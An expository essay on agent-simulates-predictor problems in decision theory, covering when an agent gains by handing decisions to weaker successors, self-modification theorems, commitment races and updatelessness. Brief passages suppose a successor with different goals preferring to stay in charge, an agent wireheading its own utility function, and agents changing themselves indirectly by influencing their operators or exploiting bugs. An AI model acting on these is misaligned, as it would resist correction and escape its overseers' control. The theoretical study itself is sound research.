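Demski gives an example in which the agent's existence takes the place of the money in the box. Someone creates an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrarily chosen utility function. The creator examines the agent's code carefully before running it, and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent loses some utility by planting flowers, but less than it would lose by never existing.

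Suppose existing is worth 100 to the agent and planting reduces that by 10. If the agent does not yet know whether it exists, it compares a policy of planting, worth 90, with a policy of not planting, worth 0 because the creator would never run the agent, and it chooses to plant. If it knows that it exists, it compares 90 with 100 and does not plant. The creator can foresee this and does not run the agent.

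Policy selection handles the first case as it handles ASP, provided the agent chooses its policy early enough and assigns a value to worlds in which nobody creates it. But Demski points out that a designer might reasonably give the agent axioms about itself, or sensory data, from which it can infer that it exists. Policy selection then helps much less, because the agent would have to choose before it could make this inference. Reducing the agent's computing power may not help either, since the inference needs very little computation.

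An older forum post, *You're in Newcomb's Box*, puts a person in the same position. Two boxes hold $100 each, and the person may take both or only Box B. The person was created by Prometheus, a god with strong but imperfect foresight, who created only embryos he expected to grow up to take Box B alone. Several commenters said they would take both boxes, because anyone who exists knows what Prometheus predicted. One replied that the same logic would lead to two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An evidential successor takes both boxes in those versions too, so it is vulnerable to a leak of this kind.

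The post then argued that natural selection puts everyone in this position, since it produced us by favouring those who have many children. Commenters objected that natural selection doesn't model anyone's future choices. We can infer from our existence that our parents had children, but not that anything predicted we would have children.

What a successor learns from existing depends on how its parent decided whether to build it. If the parent would have built it whatever the prediction, the successor learns nothing from existing. But if the parent builds a successor only after finding that the box is full, the successor learns as much from being switched on as it would from opening the box. A parent can avoid passing on this information by always building a successor. The flower-planting agent can't avoid the problem this way, because the information comes from the condition its creator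 set for making it.

### Access to the parent and its computer

A successor that doesn't know the prediction at first may be able to learn it later. If the parent is still running, the successor can ask it or watch what it does. For example, if the parent starts spending a million dollars, the successor can infer that the box is full. The parent can prevent this by shutting itself down or by cutting off contact until the successor has chosen.

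Access to a fast computer is more dangerous, since the successor could use it to simulate the predictor or rebuild the parent. Demski noted a version of this problem in policy selection. If the early stage of the agent can choose any program, it matters little which beliefs that program is given, because the program could recreate the logical inductor or construct some other set of beliefs. He thought it made sense to limit the program's running time, though he did not specify a limit. Most of the useful policies he had considered needed little running time of their own. One only compared the expected values of the available actions.

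The successor does not always have a reason to use this access. An evidential successor that expects the predictor to foresee any consultation faces the same comparison as a parent deciding whether to hand over early, and it will not consult the computer.

But the successor can make that comparison only if it treats the calculation as an act and evaluates it before performing it. A program that automatically uses all the computing time it can get never does this. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that the right decision theory should refuse to calculate certain things and instead act on a logical prior inherited from creators who could not have calculated them. If the successor lacks such a theory, a limit on its computing steps has to cover every machine it can reach as well as its own.

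### When a leak does no harm

A leak of the parent's knowledge does no harm if the successor follows a fixed rule to one-box. The parent can give such a successor all its files and test it on the predictor as often as it likes.

A successor that acts on what it learns from a leak will take both boxes. This costs it $999,000 if the predictor foresees the leak, and earns it an extra $1,000 if the predictor misses the leak and fills the box. A parent can therefore expect to profit from a secret leak only if the predictor has more than a 99.9% chance of missing it.

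Other knowledge can be worth passing on. The contributor who doubted that one could remove a digit from an inductor also argued that an agent should learn everything that would stay the same in the situation the predictor considers before choosing a policy. The usual argument that free information cannot lower an agent's expected payoff still applies to these facts.

Suppose the smaller prize is either $1,000 or $1,500,000, with equal probability, and both parent and predictor have worked out which. A successor that does not know the amount can one-box every time and get $1,000,000, whereas always taking both boxes would average only $750,500. A successor that knows the amount one-boxes when the smaller prize is $1,000 and takes both boxes when it is $1,500,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty in the second case, but the successor still averages $1,250,000. A parent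 that withheld the amount as a precaution would therefore reduce the successor's average by $250,000.

The amount is safe to pass on here because it doesn't depend on the prediction. If the organiser offered the larger sum only to agents the predictor expected to two-box, a successor that learned the amount would also learn the prediction.

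## What a weaker successor costs in later decisions

A parent that withholds too much from its successor can lose money within ASP, and can lose more afterwards if the same weak program makes later decisions. A parent that rewrites itself into a less capable program stays weak from then on, unlike one that builds a separate successor to handle the boxes and takes over again after that choice.

### When permanent weakness pays

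The payoffs of ASP are enough to compare the two, although no source makes the calculation. A successful hand-over gains $999,000, the difference between the full box and the $1,000 that the parent would otherwise get. Suppose that permanent weakness then costs $10,000 in every later decision. After *n* of them, the parent's overall gain is

$999,000 − $10,000*n*.

It is $9,000 ahead after 99 later decisions and $1,000 behind after 100.

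The parent may also meet ASP again. If a share *q* of all its decisions are like ASP, permanent weakness gains it an average of

$999,000*q* − $10,000(1 − *q*)

per decision. This is positive when *q* is more than 10,000/1,009,000, or about 1%. The threshold rises with the cost of being weak:

| Cost of weakness per ordinary decision | Ordinary decisions that one ASP pays for | Share of ASP-like decisions needed |
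|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 999 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 9 | 9.1% |
| $1,000,000 | None | 50.03% |

A parent that cares less about the distant future will accept permanent weakness more readily. Suppose it values each decision at 99% of the one before. Losing $10,000 in every later decision, forever, then counts as a loss of $990,000, so the parent would give up its abilities for good to win a single ASP. If it values each decision at 99.5% of the one before, the same losses count as $1,990,000 and it would refuse.

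Assuming that a weaker successor loses the same amount on every decision is a simplification. It makes many everyday choices as well as its parent would, because they need little computing power, but other choices need a great deal. In Dai's problem with a million boxes, where the predictor leaves only the predicted box empty, a simple and predictable successor gets nothing, while an unpredictable agent can expect $999,999. The loss from one such problem is larger than the gain from one ASP.

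Simulating other agents, the ability that does the damage in ASP, is often valuable too. Game theorists have analysed a game in which Alice decides whether to trust an AI that someone else has instructed, and can simulate it before she decides. In one equilibrium she simulates it five times out of six, and the other player tells the AI to betray her only 7% of the time, because she would usually find out. Without the simulations, nothing would deter the other player from betraying her every time she trusted the AI, and she would do better to walk away. (There is also an equilibrium in which she expects betrayal and walks away without simulating anything.)

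A permanent rewrite may change how the parent decides as well as how much it can compute. One forum contributor imagined a population of agents with an updateless or similar decision theory, in which a random mutation has turned one member into a causal decision theorist. Everyone knows about the mutation but not which member has it. When two members meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the mutant defects and the others cooperate, since they are probably facing their own kind. With the payoffs used earlier, the mutant gets 3 in each meeting, and the others get 2 when they meet one another. The contributor concluded that the mutant should be careful not to become an updateless agent or delegate to one. A causal parent in this position that permanently became an evidential or updateless one-boxer to win ASP could lose 1 in every such meeting afterwards, even if it kept all its computing power.

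### Handing over a single decision

A parent that can tell which decisions are dangerous can avoid most of these losses by handing over only those. Suppose it expects 1,000 decisions, five of which are ASPs. If it weakened itself permanently, it would gain 5 × $999,000 on the ASPs and lose 995 × $10,000 on the rest, for a net loss of $4,955,000. If it hands over only the five ASPs, it gains $4,995,000.

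The parent can gain even if it can't pick out the five ASP decisions exactly. If it narrows them down to a group of 100 suspicious decisions and hands over the whole group, it loses $950,000 on the other 95 but still gains $4,045,000 overall. The 1% threshold now applies to each decision separately, so the parent should hand over any decision where it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it faces ASP. The threshold is this low because overlooking one ASP costs about as much as a hundred needless hand-overs.

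However, the parent has to recognise ASP quickly. If it studies a problem long enough to be sure that it is ASP, it may compute the prediction along the way, and then it has no reason to hand over the decision. A permanently weak program avoids this difficulty because it never gets far enough to compute the prediction. If a parent often failed to recognise ASP in time, that would be an argument for permanent weakness.

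The parent also loses the use of its own abilities while the successor is in charge. If the successor makes other decisions during that time, each costs $10,000 on the same assumption, so the hand-over still pays if there are no more than 99 of them. The parent can reduce this cost by giving the successor control of only the boxes, provided the parent can keep making its other decisions without revealing what it knows about the prediction.

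The hand-over has to last until the offer has expired, and the predictor has to be able to tell that it will. If the parent comes back after the successor has taken the opaque box but while the transparent box is still within reach, the parent will take the transparent box and its $1,000. A predictor that foresees this will treat the parent and successor together as a two-boxer and leave the opaque box empty.

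The parent must also be able to get its abilities back. If it has overwritten its own program, it needs a stored copy and a reliable way to restore it. A successor with the same goals has good reason to help, because the restored parent would pursue those goals better, but one with different goals might prefer to stay in charge. The parent therefore has a reason to reduce the successor's computing power without changing its goals.

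### When the choice includes the calculation

A parent can hand over the decision about the boxes and keep the rest of its work only if the two are separate. They are not separate in the two variants of ASP described earlier, where the agent must simulate the predictor, either as part of its output or to decrypt the rules. A forum contributor who had proposed an algorithm for ASP discussed both variants with a critic.

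In the variant that requires the simulation as output, a permanently weak successor gets nothing because it cannot produce the simulation. Its parent can, but it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, because the predictor expected this and left one box empty. To get the million, an agent must settle on one box early and still complete the long calculation later.

The contributor's algorithm could not do this because it chose its whole output at once. It would have needed an extra step to look for ways to divide the output into pieces and consider choosing each piece separately. The agent would then adopt the division with the highest expected payoff. It would have to find that division early, while the predictor could still follow its reasoning, so it would need a rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computing to use on each. It could not try them all, because an output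 of only 100 symbols can be divided into consecutive pieces in 2^99 ways, more than 10^29. The contributor did not find the need for this change alarming, because the algorithm was meant as the simplest one that behaved correctly for good reasons, not as a finished general method.

The agent also has to trust that its later simulation will be correct, which is why the contributor suggested leaving the simulation to a subroutine. A subroutine that only executes the predictor's program line by line does no reasoning of its own, so its result is much easier to prove correct in advance.

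With the encrypted rules, the agent can't settle on one box first, because it doesn't yet know that the problem contains any boxes. The predictor also has a problem if it predicts by simulation, because it would have to simulate an agent that is simulating the predictor, and so on without end. The contributor's solution was that if the predictor can verify or assume that the agent will simulate it correctly, the predictor can skip that stage and work out what the agent would do with the decrypted rules.

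This would let the predictor finish, but the agent would still have to ignore a prediction it had already computed. The contributor did not know a good way to build that into the algorithm.

One could try to extend the subroutine idea, though the discussion does not. The parent could adopt a standing procedure for every encrypted problem, in which a subroutine runs whatever calculation yields the key, decrypts the rules, deletes the key and passes only the rules to a weak successor. The parent would adopt this procedure without knowing anything about the prediction, so the procedure would reveal nothing about it. But the parent would have to follow it in every encrypted problem, including the many in which the key contains useful information and no predictor is involved. It would have to accept a weak successor's limitations in all of those to be safe in the rare one that resembles ASP.

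The algorithm also has a weakness that affects later decisions. When the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent, the agent must rely on its estimate that those axioms are probably consistent. The critic pointed out that the agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that they are inconsistent. A predictor with inconsistent axioms could prove anything, including that the agent one-boxes, so the agent might expect the box to be full and take both. The contributor agreed that this was more serious than it had first seemed. The algorithm appears to behave sensibly only if the agent does not trust itself too much, and the contributor thought this limit on self-trust would have "terrible consequences" in problems with a sequence of decisions.

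An agent that saves money now for a purchase next year relies on its later self to make the purchase. If it doubts that it will act sensibly next year, it has less reason to save. An agent whose success in ASP depends on distrusting itself would also distrust itself in every plan with more than one step.

### Theorems about agents that can rewrite themselves

The break-even figures assume that the loss from weakness is the same in every decision. The loss could grow if a weak successor rewrites itself badly. Two papers on self-modification address this possibility, though neither discusses ASP.

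*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at every step, chooses both an act in the world and the policy that will make its next choice. It can switch to any policy that has a name in the model, such as any computer program. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and utility one step later counts for a fraction γ as much.

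Whether an agent's freedom to rewrite itself does harm depends on how the agent evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges later events by whatever utility function it will have by then. If it plays chess and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its goals, it will give itself a utility function that is always at its maximum and lose interest in winning. An "ignorant" agent judges later events by its present goals but predicts them as if its present policy would not change. It is therefore indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, and may seriously damage itself by accident.

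A "realistic" agent judges outcomes by its present goals and correctly predicts that any new policy will make its later choices. Being able to self-modify does not harm this agent. If its original policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well in the situations that actually arise. The proof starts from the assumption that the agent is about to adopt a policy that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, adopting that policy would lower its expected utility below what it could get by keeping the old one. A perfect optimiser would not do that.

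The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend directly on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption about observations mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internal workings are protected from outside interference.

A predictor that reads the agent's program violates that assumption. Suppose two agents have done the same things in the world, except that one installed a one-boxing successor before the predictor looked. That agent will find a full box, and the other will find an empty one. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, there is always an optimal policy that never modifies itself, so a perfect optimiser cannot gain by rewriting itself. All the gain from such a hand-over comes from the predictor reading the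 program, which the model excludes.

The theorem still applies to later decisions if nobody inspects the agent's program. In those decisions, a perfectly rational parent gains nothing by staying weak. It will recover its abilities after ASP if it can, and if it can tell that no more predictors are coming.

A weak successor, however, optimises imperfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent make mistakes. It keeps the assumptions that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step and that its modifications do not directly affect its surroundings. It also assumes that no human operator corrects the agent.

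Their most troubling result concerns an agent that does not always choose the best option. They call it an ε-optimiser if its expected utility, counted from the start with later steps discounted, is at most ε below the best possible. If it can rewrite itself, then by step *t* its expected future utility, now counted from step *t*, may have fallen short by as much as

ε/γ^(*t*−1),

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is all the utility there is to lose. The argument takes one line. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)δ from the point of view of the first step, and the agent's definition allows any plan whose loss is no more than ε from that point of view.

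Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The most that any agent can get is 10, so the agent starts out within 1% of perfection. The possible loss is then:

| Steps after the start | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 6.8 |
| 44 or more | 10 |

In an example that is not from the paper, an agent could adopt a policy that acts perfectly for 44 steps and achieves nothing from then on. This reduces the value measured from the first step by less than 0.1, so the agent still counts as an ε-optimiser. With heavier discounting, the decline can come sooner. If γ is 0.8, the most an agent can get is 5, and it could achieve nothing after 18 steps.

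Mistakes in what the agent knows do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about their surroundings or a discount factor that is too low. In each case, the agent can lose no more than it could if it were unable to rewrite itself. The agent keeps choosing what is best according to its nearly correct knowledge, so it never adopts a policy it considers worse. For example, if its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs.

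These are limits on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every ε-optimiser will decline like this. They also point out that an agent that really cares less about the future loses at most ε by its own standards. The decline matters if the designer cares about the long run and added discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

The distinction between poor choices and poor knowledge matters for the design of a successor. A successor that lacks only the prediction, and otherwise chooses well, resembles the agents whose losses stay constant. One that lacks computing power may also fail to find the best option, which is the kind of error that can grow. Yet limiting computing steps is the more reliable way to keep a successor ignorant, since an inductor can work out facts that its parent withheld. The method that best prevents leakage may therefore be the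 riskier one in the long run. (The match is not exact, because the model has no logical uncertainty. A successor with too few steps to finish a calculation could count as having poor knowledge, as choosing poorly, or both.)

A parent that forbids its successor to change its own code may not prevent the decline if the successor runs for a long time. Tětek and colleagues note that an agent can change itself indirectly, by influencing its operators or exploiting its own bugs, and that many small changes can add up to an almost unlimited ability to self-modify. Telling the successor how unreliable it is may not help either, because its reasoning about its own errors is open to the same errors.

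Handing over a single decision is a better safeguard because the formula limits the loss to at most ε at the first step, and the possible loss grows only as the agent keeps running. If the parent resumes control after the successor chooses between the boxes, it also provides the outside correction that the model excludes.

### Opponents who want something

The predictor in ASP gains nothing by filling the box or leaving it empty. But many later opponents will have stakes of their own, and some may have made themselves weak for the same reason as the parent. In a bargaining game for $10, for example, a weak player can demand $9 and leave $1 for a stronger one that foresees the demand. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which the demands are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and both players get nothing if the total is more than 10.

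The post quotes Soares and Fallenstein, who compare the weak player's inability to predict its opponent to a first-mover advantage, and find it unsatisfactory that being better at predicting should leave a player worse off. A parent could gain the same advantage by replacing itself with a successor that names 9 and cannot predict the other player. But two such successors playing each other would both get nothing, so whether a parent gains by sending one depends on how many others have done the same.

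Suppose a share *w* of the opponents are weak players who always name 9, and the rest are strong players who predict their opponent and give the best response. Suppose also that two strong players settle on $5 each. A weak player then gets $9 from each strong opponent and nothing from each weak one, for an average of 9(1 − *w*). A strong player gets 5(1 − *w*) + *w*. (The calculation is not from the sources.)

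| Share of weak players | Weak player's average | Strong player's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| 80% | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| All | $0 | $1.00 |

A parent earns more by sending a weak successor until four-fifths of the opponents are weak. If every parent reasons this way, the share of weak players rises to 80% and everyone averages $1.80, which is 64% less than the $5 each would have had if none had weakened itself.

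#### Refusing to reward a hand-over

If a parent builds a successor to exploit a strong player, that player might refuse to give way to the successor. One commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* made this argument about Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. It makes sense to swerve for a madman who never swerves. But if a clever driver has become a madman because others swerve for madmen, the choice to swerve or crash also affects whether clever drivers become madmen in the first place. A player who is prepared to crash into a formerly clever madman can prevent this from happening.

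In the bargaining game, such a refusal costs a strong player only $1, which it gives up by answering a demand for $9 with a demand for $5. If the parent can foresee this, it will expect a successor that demands $9 to get nothing, and may keep the decision and settle for $5. The threat works only on parents that can foresee it, so it has no effect on a human who was always weak and merely assumes that the other side will give in. A weak successor with a strong parent may therefore meet resistance that an ordinary weak player would not.

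Someone replied to this commenter that the refusal requires an agent to be logically updateless, which nobody knows how to achieve in general. Once a strong driver has proved that the madman won't swerve, it will treat this as a fixed fact and swerve, unless something in its design stops it from using the proof. The same person added that thinking longer can also make an agent too hard to predict, so that it loses chances to cooperate.

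The commenter then formally defined an agent that takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove it will get. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. When asked what a human with far less computing power should do against it, the commenter conceded that the human could safely drive on if they assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, the human could not rule out that the agent would falsely prove that the human would swerve. As in orthonormal's proof-based version of ASP, the player that does well has less computing power and stronger axioms.

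#### The race to commit

In the bargaining game, any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own number. There are eleven such pairs. Players who name numbers from different equilibria either leave part of the sum unclaimed or get nothing. As another participant in the same discussion noted, the best strategy depends on which equilibrium the other player is aiming for, so no strategy is best against everyone.

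Demski observes that an updateless agent, by committing early, has the upper hand against opponents that wait to see what others do. In Chicken it can bully them, or commit to ignoring bullies, and they have to respond to whatever it has decided. But when two updateless agents meet, each has to decide without seeing the other's decision. Other agents could use past experience to guess what an opponent will do, but an updateless agent tries to choose its policy before taking that experience into account. Two updateless agents therefore end up in the same race as policy-selecting players, each trying to make the least informed decision.

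Forum contributors call such contests commitment races, after the title of a post from August 2019. Each side wants to commit first so that the other has to adapt, and each shortens its own deliberation to get ahead. Handing the decision to a weak successor is one way to enter the race. In ASP the parent needs to act before it computes the prediction, but it has no rival trying to act first. In a bargaining game the parent does have such a rival, and the longer the parent spends checking whether the rival has already committed, the more time the rival has to do so.

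With the figures above, a parent should send a successor that demands $9 unless it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival has already done the same. Two parents that each put this chance at 50% will both send such a successor and get nothing.

Experience could help players avoid such collisions, but Demski is cautious about how much. In most accounts, players reach an equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination, and learning from the results. Repetition makes new kinds of cooperation possible, but it also creates many more equilibria, and the results known as the Folk Theorem imply that rational players can end up in some very bad ones. Demski suggests that an agent might *learn* to be updateless, acquiring the policies an updateless agent would want instead of deriving them all from fixed initial beliefs. He is unsure whether this would help several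 agents coordinate.

An agent can learn from a collision only if it can change its behaviour afterwards. A parent that handed over a single bargain and got nothing can find out how common weak players have become. If they make up more than 80% of its opponents, it can make the next decision itself, predict that its opponent will demand 9, and take the remaining $1. A parent that has permanently become a program that names 9 will keep naming 9 even then.

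## Whether a reflectively stable agent would ever hand over

In most of the cases so far, the parent hands over because it expects to choose badly once it has computed the prediction. An agent that disagrees with its own future choices would rewrite itself if it could. A *reflectively stable* agent would not want to change how it decides.

### What the wish for a successor reveals

The argument that a stable agent would never want a successor that decides differently has four premises:

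1. The parent expects to get more if the successor chooses than if it chooses itself.
2. The parent could make the successor's choice itself.
3. The payoff depends on the choice, not on which program makes it.
4. An agent that expects to pick an option it now considers worse than another within its reach would want to change how it decides.

The first three imply that the parent expects to choose worse than it could. The fourth implies that it then wants to change how it decides, so it is not stable. A stable agent in ASP would already take the single box and would gain nothing by having another program take it.

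Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) reach the same conclusion more briefly in *Understanding Trust*. They write that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Their example is causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent would install a one-boxer if it could before the predictor looked.

In ASP, the third premise is the most doubtful. The predictor has to derive the choice, and it may find a short program easier to analyse than a powerful one. Suppose it recognises a capable one-boxer 60% of the time and a short one-boxing program 99% of the time, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A parent that would have taken one box anyway can expect $600,000 if it decides for itself and $990,000 if it hands over. This parent may be perfectly stable, since its successor makes the choice it would have made. It uses the successor as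 a kind of certificate. (No source discusses this case.)

The fourth premise is about more than keeping to one's plans. Philosophers have studied "sophisticated" choosers, who predict what their later selves will do and adopt the best plan those selves will carry out. A sophisticated parent that knows it will two-box never plans to one-box, so it never abandons a plan. But it is not stable, because it would still accept an offer to become a one-boxer.

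Forum contributors call the agent that X would turn itself into "son of X". One complaint about this approach is that it is indirect, because to find out what X will do, we have to analyse a second agent that we probably understand less well. Someone replied that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. That is reasonable if X can count on replacing itself in time. But in ASP, the parent has to replace itself before it computes the prediction, and a parent that can stop before then already has the restraint it wanted from a successor.

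### Other reasons for delegating

An agent can also delegate without expecting to regret its own choices. If it gives a long sum to a faster subroutine, or replaces its code with a shorter version that produces the same outputs, it saves time and decides as before. When Demski asks in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* whether a policy-selecting agent would replace itself, he sets aside changes that only optimise code and cases in which someone offers a large reward for self-modification.

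Even a stable agent can accept a successor that decides differently if it is rewarded for modifying itself. If someone pays it to start choosing alphabetically, it may agree even though its new program will choose badly, because the money depends on which program it runs. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a 2018 post by Demski, one participant noted that a severe enough threat could have the same effect and concluded that not every wish to edit oneself is an inconsistency.

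The same participant suggested a test for telling the cases apart. An agent is inconsistent if it regrets decisions that will result from changes in its beliefs, provided it can foresee those changes and they come from its normal operation. Finishing a calculation is part of normal operation, but threats and bribes are not. The parent in ASP can foresee that it will finish its simulation and then take both boxes, and it regrets this in advance, so by this test its wish for a successor is a sign of instability.

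### Ignoring what one has observed

Updateless decision theory is meant to remove this kind of regret. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor, Omega, asks the agent for $10 if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45,

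and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once they see heads, causal and evidential agents refuse, because tails no longer has any weight in their calculations and paying just loses $10. Before the toss, each of them would therefore like to install a successor that pays. An updateless agent doesn't need one. After seeing heads, it still compares the policies using the probabilities it had before the toss, so it agrees with its earlier self and pays.

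A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that consistency forces an agent to become fully updateless. If someone offers an ordinary expected-utility maximiser the chance today to become an agent that will pay tomorrow, it should accept. The commenter thought studying theories that lack this consistency was a waste of time, since an AI would soon abandon them.

An updateless agent can still act on what it sees. Demski and colleagues describe a version in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega shows the agent several demonstration tosses before the real one. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing those same demonstrations. The agent should then use them to estimate *h*, the probability of heads, and pay if

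$100(1 − *h*) > $10*h*,

which means that *h* is less than 10/11. If the demonstrations suggest that *h* is 95%, paying would lose $4.50 on average, so the agent should refuse. But if Omega averages over all the demonstrations that the agent might have seen, the agent does best to ignore them and pay. The agent should update on the demonstrations exactly when Omega does so in working out what the agent would have done.

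### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads. An agent that is updateless only about its observations may calculate the digit while choosing a policy, and if the digit is even, it will refuse to pay. Before the calculation, it would have wanted a successor that pays. The parent in ASP is unstable in the same way, except that it may calculate the prediction instead of the digit.

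The discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* includes a proof-based model in which the agent does pay. The agent searches only short proofs, and the predictor searches medium-length ones, long enough to simulate the agent. Only a long proof can settle which way the logical coin falls. If the coin falls one way, paying costs the agent 100. If it falls the other way, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, provided the predictor can prove the agent would have paid.

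The agent adds up each policy's payoffs in the two cases and picks the policy with the higher total. It finds a short proof that paying yields −100 in one case and 10,000 in the other, for a total of 9,900. Refusing could beat this only if the predictor proved that the agent would pay when asked. But the predictor can also prove by simulation that a refusing agent refuses. Together, these two proofs would form a medium-length proof that the coin did not fall the way that leads to the request. The set-up rules out any proof that short, so the agent pays.

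The contributor who proposed this model saw a serious problem with it. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It doesn't know that the coin is hard to settle, and an agent too weak to settle the coin is also too weak to prove that it's hard. As far as the agent can tell, there may be a medium-length proof that the coin fell the favourable way, in which case the predictor would reward even agents that refuse. Demski replied that a logical inductor might be able to guess that the coin is hard to settle, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography.

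The agent must still settle how much to work out before it chooses, a problem that also arises in policy selection. Suppose the coin's outcome depends on whether some large number is prime. Many rules of thumb would change the agent's estimate of the odds without settling the question, and Demski sees no clear point at which the agent should stop applying them.

Whether the agent should pay also depends on how Omega chose the fact. One participant imagined Omega asking for $1 and explaining that it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4. If Omega always looks for complicated false statements, the agent should never pay, however unsure it is about each statement, because Omega will never give the reward. But if Omega is equally likely to pick true statements, it may make sense to pay even when the statement is obviously false, as part of a policy that does well on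 average.

### Why ASP is the easier case

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" problems. ASP is Demski's example of an all-upside problem, since the agent that follows the updateless policy gets the gain itself. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the gain goes to another possible self, and the agent who is asked for money no longer believes that self is real.

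In ASP, a one-boxer that the predictor recognises ends up richer than a two-boxer, however likely it thought a full box was before it chose its policy. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays ends up $10 poorer than if it had refused. Its reason for paying depends on its earlier beliefs, and it would have had no reason to pay if it had thought heads more than ten times as likely as tails.

A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both problems. An agent that has computed that the box is empty gets nothing if it takes only that box, and its one-boxing policy helps only by ensuring that it never faces an empty box. A reply accepted this but said the problems still differ, because ruling out some possible worlds through a commitment is definitely an improvement in all-upside problems and a gamble in mixed-upside ones.

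So an agent doesn't have to be fully updateless about logical facts to do without a successor in ASP. Demski notes that asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, handled all-upside problems but not mixed-upside ones. He suggests combining a mechanism that handles all-upside problems perfectly with one that gives weaker guarantees for the rest. Asked later about the distinction, he said he still used it but had no significant results from it yet. He also did not know how to make the all-upside mechanism fit well with logical induction.

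### Directing a stronger self

Garrabrant's 2017 post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* connects the difficulty of ignoring logical facts with stability. In the simple models where updateless theory works, the agent knows every logical fact from the start, so it never becomes more powerful. One can therefore treat the agent at the beginning of time as the only agent. It writes a policy that its later stages follow without thinking. For ten coin tosses, the policy could list an action for each of the 1,024 possible sequences.

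An agent that learns logical facts becomes smarter over time. Garrabrant argues that such an agent is stable only if its past and future selves never want different things, and that this requires a single agent at the centre of control throughout. This central agent must be simple enough for the full agent to follow in its earliest steps, when it has computed very little. The full agent must still follow it after becoming a powerful optimiser, so it must use its power to serve something much simpler than itself. Garrabrant calls logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory.

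A weaker successor avoids this difficulty as long as it never grows stronger. The parent is more capable, so it can work out what the successor will do by studying its program. But if the parent later resumes control, a strong agent again has to respect a decision that a weak one made. In ASP, the parent can avoid this by waiting until the offer expires before it resumes control. A lasting solution would need the strong agent to respect such decisions on its own.

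One forum participant described how a stable agent might handle ASP. The agent can know the prediction as long as it doesn't use that knowledge when choosing a policy for responding to it. It can then immediately apply the policy to the prediction it knows. This makes ASP equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which an updateless agent takes only one box. On this account, a powerful agent reasons like a weak one so that others can follow its reasoning.

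Policy selection is one attempt to build a reflectively stable agent. An early stage of the agent chooses a program for a later stage to follow. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers an agent that picks one policy for a whole series of decisions. Demski thinks one could probably prove that this policy would have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast. If the other policy would do better, the current one could use the logical inductor to predict what the other would do, and do the same. In ASP, for example, a policy that would otherwise install a one-boxer could take one box itself. The argument does not cover replacements that need much more computing time.

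Demski did not find this very satisfying, because the agent's policy is locked in and might not be clever enough to copy better ones. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be consistent, but he thought policy selection was unlikely to lead to one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he described a more general difficulty: thinking longer is a kind of updating, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid.

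### Theorems about trust

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove that some updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. They divide an agent's life into moments that each make one decision. One moment *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent's properties *tile* if its earlier moments trust its later ones to keep them. Earlier research on tiling mostly studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and ran into difficulties with Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble in Troll Bridge. *Understanding Trust* instead studies agents that maximise expected utility, for which this obstacle does not arise.

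In the model, a self-modifying act fixes what the agent will do in response to some other observation. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. In these terms, a parent performs a self-modifying act when it hands over to a fixed one-boxer, because doing so fixes the later choice between the boxes.

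The theorems cover Dai's first two versions of updateless decision theory: UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately, and UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once.

| Agent | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | The payoff depends only on outward behaviour | The agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy |
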